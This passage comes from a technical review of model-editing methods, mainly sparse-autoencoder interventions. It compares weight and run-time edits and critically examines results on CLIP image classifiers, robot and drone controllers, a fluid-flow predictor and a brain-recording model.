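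Flovik also tested an adapted version of ROME and ordinary run-time steering with the same latents. Both removed a class about as well as SALVE did, so SALVE's advantages are the threshold and the lack of extra computation at run time, rather than a more precise edit.

### Run-time and weight edits compared

A model's owner can undo any of these edits by restoring a saved copy of the old weights. ROME's change also has a recognisable form, which *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) uses to identify the edited layer. An edit to the weights is kept when the model is copied, but it can still fail under attack. Fine-tuning, for example, quickly recovers knowledge that RMU removed. Turani and colleagues report that even rounding the weights to fewer digits, a common way to save memory, can partly reverse unlearning by weight changes, while their run-time edit still worked after such rounding.

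MEMIT needs substantial time and data before the model runs. *Joint Knowledge Editing for Information Enrichment and Probability Promotion* (2024) reports that MEMIT takes about nine hours to make 10,000 edits to the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J, and uses 100,000 text samples to estimate *C*. The SAE methods need a trained SAE in addition to the data listed below.

| Method | How to undo it | Extra run-time cost | Data needed | Scope | Side effects found | Survives copying the weights? |
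|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative SAE clamp | Switch it off | SAE at one layer | Texts on the topic and other texts | Topic | More MMLU errors than RMU | No |
| Dynamic guardrails | Switch them off | SAE and gate | As above, or latent labels | Topic or set of texts | Under 1% of MMLU accuracy lost | No |
| Key paths | Switch them off | A few vector additions | Labelled examples of conflicts | Any document in the prompt | 1–5 points lost where the model already followed the document | No |
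| ROME | Subtract the added matrix | None | One fact and general text | One fact, one direction | Other facts change after many edits | Yes |
| MEMIT | Subtract the added matrices | None | List of facts and general text | Up to thousands of facts | As ROME, but slower to appear | Yes |
| RMU | Restore the old weights | None | Texts on the topic and other texts | Topic | Loss of related harmless knowledge and fluency | Yes |
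| *CRISP* | Remove the LoRA change | None | Dangerous and harmless texts in the same field | Topic | Smaller losses than RMU in most tests | Yes |
| SALVE | Restore the final layer | None | Images labelled by class | Class or visual concept | Small with 10 classes, larger with 100 | Yes |

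## Image, robot and simulation models

SALVE's edits to image classifiers were easy to score because the images had labels. Edits to other models that don't write text are also easy to score without a language model as judge, because a robot either completes its task or fails, and researchers can compare a simulation with a target.

### Reconstructions that lower a model's loss

CLIP is an OpenAI image model that matches pictures with captions. It classifies a photo by comparing the photo's vector with a caption vector for each class and picking the closest. The photo's vector comes from the class token, an extra position that gathers information from the image patches.

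In *Prisma*, Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) released more than 80 SAEs and related tools for CLIP and another image model, DINO. They replaced the activations at one layer at a time with unedited reconstructions and discarded the error. This sometimes lowered the loss, whereas reconstructions raised it in all nine language models that Delisle and Tan tested. With 64 active latents on the class token, CLIP's loss fell from 6.7622 to 6.7578 at the last layer. In DINO, the loss fell at five of the 12 layers, by at most 0.016 nats, and rose at the other seven, by up to 0.121 nats.

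Joseph and colleagues suggest the SAE removes noise. An SAE with few active latents can rebuild only patterns that recur across many images, so details peculiar to one photo become part of the reconstruction error. If those details mostly distract from the class, the model does better without them. However, some of the SAEs that lowered the loss used about 1,000 latents on the class token to rebuild an activation with 768 entries, so sparsity would hardly have forced them to drop anything. Another SAE for the class token raised the loss at the last layer to 6.7853. Joseph and colleagues say the cause remains unclear.

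The improvement in CLIP is also hard to interpret. Replacing the activation with zeros gives a loss of 6.908, which is ln 1000, the loss from guessing evenly among ImageNet's 1,000 classes. CLIP's normal loss is only slightly lower, although CLIP classifies most ImageNet photos correctly. The loss calculation probably left out the factor of about 100 by which CLIP normally multiplies its similarity scores. Without it, a reconstruction could lower the loss just by making CLIP more confident about photos it already classified correctly.

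*Beyond Interpretability*, first posted in June 2025, also replaced the class token's activation at CLIP's last layer, with reconstructions from smaller SAEs. Accuracy usually fell, by as much as 20 percentage points on one dataset.

Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, trained new classifiers on SAE codes instead of inserting reconstructions. For DINOv2, a classifier trained on SAE codes reached 83.8% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 83.2% for one trained on ordinary activations. On paintings, cartoons and sculptures of ImageNet classes, using SAE codes lowered accuracy from 75.2% to 66.3%. An SAE trained on photographs may discard information needed to recognise a cartoon.

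### Steering CLIP without labels

*Beyond Interpretability* multiplies all the latents active on an image by the same factor, keeps the reconstruction error, and then rescales the activation to its original length. The best factor for CIFAR-100, a set of small photos in 100 classes, is about 2.

The table compares this edit with full replacement. CUB-200 contains 200 kinds of bird, and Tiny-ImageNet has 200 classes of objects and animals. Each cell gives accuracy for two versions of CLIP, ViT-B/32 and ViT-B/16.

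| | CIFAR-100 | CUB-200 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 61.1% / 64.0% | 51.8% / 55.1% | 56.6% / 61.1% |
| Unedited reconstruction | 58.2% / 63.4% | 48.1% / 51.4% | 36.3% / 54.8% |
| Latents × 1.5, error discarded | 62.7% / 66.8% | 49.4% / 53.3% | 39.5% / 58.8% |
| Latents strengthened, error kept | 64.5% / 68.1% | 52.7% / 56.1% | 58.1% / 62.9% |

Accuracy improved on all three datasets only with the version that keeps the reconstruction error. The gains were small (0.9 to 4.1 percentage points), but the edit needs no labels and adds less than 0.1% to the computation. C-TPT, a method that adjusts CLIP's text prompt for each image, did about as well on the first two datasets and five points better on Tiny-ImageNet with ViT-B/32.

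The gains may depend little on individual latents. If the SAE reconstructed activations perfectly, $\hat{x}$ would equal $x$, and the edit would only exaggerate how the image's activation differs from the SAE's centre. The average activation could replace that centre, so this edit wouldn't need an SAE.

A second experiment did select latents. For each image, the researchers retrieved 50 similar training images, split them into two groups using CLIP's own predictions, and steered along the difference between the groups' average SAE codes. This raised CIFAR-100 accuracy to 77.1% with ViT-B/32, but the same procedure on ordinary activations reached 77.2%. The SAE version was better in four of six comparisons, but clearly so only on birds. As in the safety experiments with language models, most of the benefit came from the examples used to build the vector.

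### Using reconstruction error to decide whether to edit

An SAE can reconstruct an image's activation poorly if its training data contained few similar images. Strengthening the SAE's latents then pushes the activation in the wrong direction. *Beyond Interpretability* therefore calculates the FVU for each image instead of averaging the errors over a dataset. The square root of an image's FVU is roughly the ratio of the length of the edit's unwanted part to that of its intended part. For an image with an FVU of 0.21, which is the average for CIFAR-100 with an SAE trained on all three datasets, the unwanted part is about 46% as long as the intended part. For an image with an FVU of 1.93, the average for birds, it is about 39% longer.

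The researchers edit an image only if its FVU is below a threshold. They set the threshold at a percentile of the FVU on unlabelled training images from CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, then used it for every dataset. The table shows results at the 99th percentile for ViT-B/32. The "shared" SAE was trained on the first three datasets but not on the last six.

| Dataset | No edit | SAE trained on this dataset | Shared SAE, always edit | Shared SAE, FVU rule | Images edited under the rule |
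|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 61.1% | 64.5% | 64.6% | 64.6% | 100% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 56.6% | 58.1% | 59.7% | 58.7% | 98.6% |
| CUB-200 | 51.8% | 52.7% | 48.8% | 51.8% | 0.6% |
| Aircraft | 24.9% | 27.7% | 18.6% | 24.9% | 0.1% |
| Food | 80.7% | 81.2% | 81.1% | 80.7% | 0.9% |
| Flowers | 63.7% | 64.8% | 64.1% | 64.3% | 22.7% |
| Caltech101 (objects) | 78.5% | 81.0% | 79.7% | 78.8% | 23.8% |
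| SUN (scenes) | 51.8% | 54.8% | 45.8% | 51.9% | 7.0% |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 31.6% | 34.7% | 30.8% | 31.6% | 85.5% |

The rule prevented losses of about six points on aircraft and scenes, mainly by leaving nearly all of those images unedited. It improved average accuracy very little compared with no editing. Across the six new datasets, average accuracy was 55.2% with no edit, 53.3% when every image was edited, 55.4% with the rule, and 57.4% with a separate SAE for each dataset. Training a new SAE requires only unlabelled images, so it is often the better option.

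A low FVU also doesn't guarantee that an edit will help. With the threshold at the 90th percentile, the rule edited 54% of the satellite images and accuracy fell to 30.4%, lower than when none or all of the images were edited.

One result looks like an error. At the 99.5th percentile, the rule left 0.66% of Tiny-ImageNet images unedited, yet accuracy was 1.09 points lower than when every image was edited. Leaving that many images unedited can change accuracy by at most 0.66 points, so the two tests probably used different edit strengths.

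The gates used for refusals and unlearning check what a text is about, while the FVU rule checks whether the SAE can represent the input, so the two kinds of gate could be used together.

### Robots that follow instructions

Jin and colleagues studied two models that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. OpenVLA outputs each movement as seven tokens. In π0.5, a vision-language part processes the images and instruction, and an action part produces a series of continuous movements. Both models performed simulated household tasks, such as putting a bowl on a plate.

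Before making any edits, Jin and colleagues inserted reconstructions and discarded the error:

| Model and layer | FVU | Success, original | Success with reconstructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, layer 0 | 0.089 | 68.0% | 0% |
| OpenVLA, layer 16 | 0.001 | 68.0% | 0% |
| OpenVLA, layer 24 | 0.002 | 68.0% | 0.2% |
| OpenVLA, layer 31 | 0.005 | 68.0% | 34.8% |
| π0.5, vision-language part (four layers) | 0.004–0.037 | 96.8% | 95.8–97.8% |
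| π0.5, action part (four layers) | 0.003–0.041 | 96.4% | 95.8–97.2% |

FVU predicted behaviour even less well here than in language models. At layer 16 of OpenVLA, the SAE explained 99.9% of the variance, but the robot never succeeded. Only 3% of the SAE's latents were ever active. Both facts would make sense if one direction accounted for nearly all the variance, as in many language models, and the SAE reconstructed little else.

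Jin and colleagues attribute the failures to OpenVLA's output format. Each of the seven tokens stands for one of 256 ranges of movement, so a small error can select the wrong range. The robot often barely moved, so its camera view stayed the same and the model kept outputting the same tiny movements.

Jin and colleagues kept the reconstruction error when they edited latents. To find promising latents to edit, they located turning points in the path of the robot's hand and grouped them into events, such as grasping or releasing an object. They then looked for latents whose activity changed sharply at those events. Switching off one of the top five in OpenVLA lowered the success rate from 68.0% to 48.8% on average. Switching off a random latent gave 68.7%, and switching off the latents with the highest average activity gave 63.5%.

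π0.5 responded very differently. Switching off one latent in its vision-language part barely mattered, while switching off a highly ranked latent in the action part usually reduced success to almost zero. Random latents in the action part did much less damage. The damage was not specific to a task, since latents chosen for one task harmed another about as much. These latents may help to produce any movement at all, or switching them off may break a cancellation between latents, as happens in language models.

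Gentler edits could change how a robot did its task. Multiplying one action latent by 1.5 made the robot lift a bowl 6.1 cm higher than usual, and another latent added 7.2 cm in a different task. The robot succeeded in all 50 trials. But Jin and colleagues picked these two latents from 12 after seeing the results. One of the two came from the random group, so finding it did not require their ranking.

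Jin and colleagues told a real robot arm to approach red or yellow poker chips. Weakening certain latents moved the arm further from the requested colour, but they could not reliably control which colour it approached. They limited the strength of these edits because small increases had caused sudden failures in simulation, and a real arm could injure someone.

### A learned controller for drones

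In *Steering Multirobot Behavior via Closed-Loop Affine Activation Editing*, Das, Chiu and colleagues (2026) edited a model that flies eight simulated drones to their goals while avoiding collisions. A fixed multiplier cannot adjust to what a robot is doing, so they trained a second, smaller network to choose the edit at every time step.

The SAE reads a 30-number activation that combines information about the drone, its neighbours and nearby obstacles. Das and colleagues selected the latents most strongly correlated with the behaviour they wanted to change. For each one, the controller chooses a multiplier $m_i$ between 0.5 and 10 and an offset $c_i$ between −0.1 and 0.1:

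$$z'_i = m_i z_i + c_i$$

The software decodes the result and discards the reconstruction error. Using unedited reconstructions only slightly reduced the share of drones that reached their goals safely, from 99.7% to 99.0%.

Das and colleagues trained a separate controller by trial and error for each of three goals: following a set speed and direction, flying in a square formation, and avoiding surveillance cameras. The table shows averages over 1,000 simulated environments.

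| | Original | With controller |
|---|---|---|
| Velocity error (m/s) | 0.322 | 0.085 |
| Flights without collisions | 99.0% | 98.7% |
| Formation error | 0.280 | 0.086 |
| Flights without collisions | 99.5% | 98.5% |
| Camera sightings per flight | 3,597 | 1,151 |
| Flights without collisions | 99.1% | 96.5% |

These changes were large and had few side effects, but they required both multipliers and offsets. Multipliers alone hardly changed the behaviour. Offsets alone worked nearly as well as the full edit for formations and cameras, but the share of flights without collisions fell to 76.4% and 45.8% respectively. Adding a fixed multiple of one decoder direction, as in most language-model steering, made the formation worse and left only 22.3% of flights free of collisions.

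Much of the success must come from the controller, which receives information that the original model lacks, such as the target speed or the positions of the cameras. But where the controller acts also matters. A controller with the same inputs that directly adjusted the motor commands reduced the velocity error only to 0.269, and almost no drones reached their goals.

Editing all 30 numbers of the activation without an SAE also failed, with a formation error of 0.797. The SAE may have helped by giving the controller a few relevant latents to adjust. The limits on $m_i$ and $c_i$ might also have suited the latents better than the raw activation.

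Fine-tuning the original model reduced the formation error to 0.199, with 93.5% of flights free of collisions. The fine-tuned model did better early in training and then got worse, so stopping earlier would have made the comparison closer. Das and colleagues also ran the formation controller on four real drones without further training, and the drones stayed together while passing obstacles.

### Correcting the timing of a fluid simulation

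In *Sparse Autoencoders as a Steering Basis for Phase Synchronization*, Hu, Glatt and Liu (2026) edited a network that predicts how a fluid flows past a cylinder. The flow sheds swirls at regular intervals, and the network can predict the right swirls at the wrong time. Hu and colleagues tried to move the prediction forward by eight frames, about a third of a cycle.

The network computes a 128-number activation at each point in the fluid, and the SAE turns it into 1,024 latents. The edit has three steps:

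1. Find pairs of latents that oscillate at the same frequency, about a quarter of a cycle apart.
2. Summarise each latent's values across the fluid as a combination of eight spatial patterns.
3. Rotate the pair's coefficients for each pattern, $c_1$ and $c_2$, by an angle θ that can change slowly over time.

The rotation is

$$c_1' = c_1\cos\theta - c_2\sin\theta, \qquad c_2' = c_1\sin\theta + c_2\cos\theta$$

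If $c_1$ is cos ω*t* and $c_2$ is sin ω*t*, the new values are cos(ω*t* + θ) and sin(ω*t* + θ). The oscillation keeps its size and moves to a later point in its cycle. A shift of a third of a cycle corresponds to θ = 120°.

Hu and colleagues applied the same procedure to SAE latents, principal components (PCA) and the raw activation. They also tried ordinary edits to single latents. The table shows how much each method reduced the squared error in the horizontal velocity.

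| Method | Reduction in error |
|---|---|
| Rotation, SAE latents | 26.1% |
| Rotation, principal components | 16.0% |
| Rotation, raw activation | 4.1% |
| Adding a constant to SAE latents | 0.0% |
| Scaling SAE latents | −118.6% |
| Clamping SAE latents | −494.1% |

Clamping fails because a latent held at one value can no longer oscillate. The scaling result is odd, because Hu and colleagues optimised the scale factor, and a factor of 1 would have left the latents unchanged. Their search for the best factor may have gone wrong.

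The SAE did best even though the rotation discards the SAE's reconstruction error, while PCA with all 128 components and the raw activation lose no information. This disadvantage was probably small, because adding a constant also used the SAE and left the prediction error unchanged.

Hu and colleagues credit the SAE's advantage to its sparse latents, which separate the swirls from the rest of the flow. The number of latents may also have helped, since 1,024 latents form about 524,000 pairs, while 128 components form only 8,128. They chose each method's best settings on the same simulation they used for the final score, but this does not explain the gap, because even the worst SAE setting reduced the error by 21.3%.

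The practical benefit is less certain. After the best edit, the typical error was still 99% as large as the typical target value, so predicting zero everywhere would have scored almost the same. The target was also the network's own prediction shifted by eight frames, so in this test an engineer could have matched it exactly by reading the prediction eight frames later. The method would be more useful if it worked with real sensor readings, on flows where the timing error changes.

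### A model trained on brain recordings

In *Beyond Black Boxes*, Freeman, Shamash and colleagues (2025) inserted an SAE just before the output layer of POYO+, a transformer that uses recordings from a mouse's brain to predict what the mouse sees and does. The SAE rebuilds a 64-number activation from 20 of its 192 latents, and the software discards the reconstruction error.

The unedited reconstructions lowered the R² for running speed, the share of its variance that the model predicts, from 0.57 to about 0.52. Accuracy at identifying the direction and frequency of moving stripes fell from 45% to about 40%. These losses are noticeable given that the SAE explains 88.5% of the activation's variance.

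Switching off latents associated with one direction mainly reduced accuracy for that direction. Freeman and colleagues also switched off latents associated with SST cells, a type of neuron. A separate classifier then recognised recordings from these cells 56% of the time, down from 73%, while its accuracy for another type, VIP cells, did not change significantly. Some information about SST cells remained because certain latents responded to both cell types.

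These edits are easier to predict because only a linear layer follows the SAE. The effects of several latents on the model's output therefore add up exactly, unlike the effects of edits in the middle of a language model.

### Why some of these models are easier to edit

An SAE can compress a small model's activations much less than a large model's. The table compares the number of latents active at once with the number of entries in the activation.

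| Model | Active latents / entries | Cost of unedited reconstructions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B (language model) | 64 / 3,584 | 12% rise in perplexity |
| OpenVLA | 64 / 4,096 | Success falls from 68% to between 0% and 35% |
| π0.5, action part | 64 / 1,024 | Less than 1 point of success |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 64 / 768 | 3 to 20 points of accuracy |
| POYO+ | 20 / 64 | About 5 points of accuracy |
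| Fluid simulation | About 127 / 128 | Probably very small |

The SAE for the fluid simulation uses almost as many numbers as the activation itself, so it should lose little. But compression doesn't explain every result, since CLIP lost more than the action part of π0.5, even though both SAEs used 64 latents and CLIP's activation is smaller.

Narrow tasks also let the SAE train on the same kind of data that the model will process later, and they offer a clear measure of success, which makes it possible to train a controller, as with the drones. A language model has to handle far more varied inputs, and a single score rarely captures what its users want. But the method can fail even on narrow tasks. Jin and colleagues trained a separate SAE for each group of robot tasks, and OpenVLA still failed when they inserted the reconstructions.
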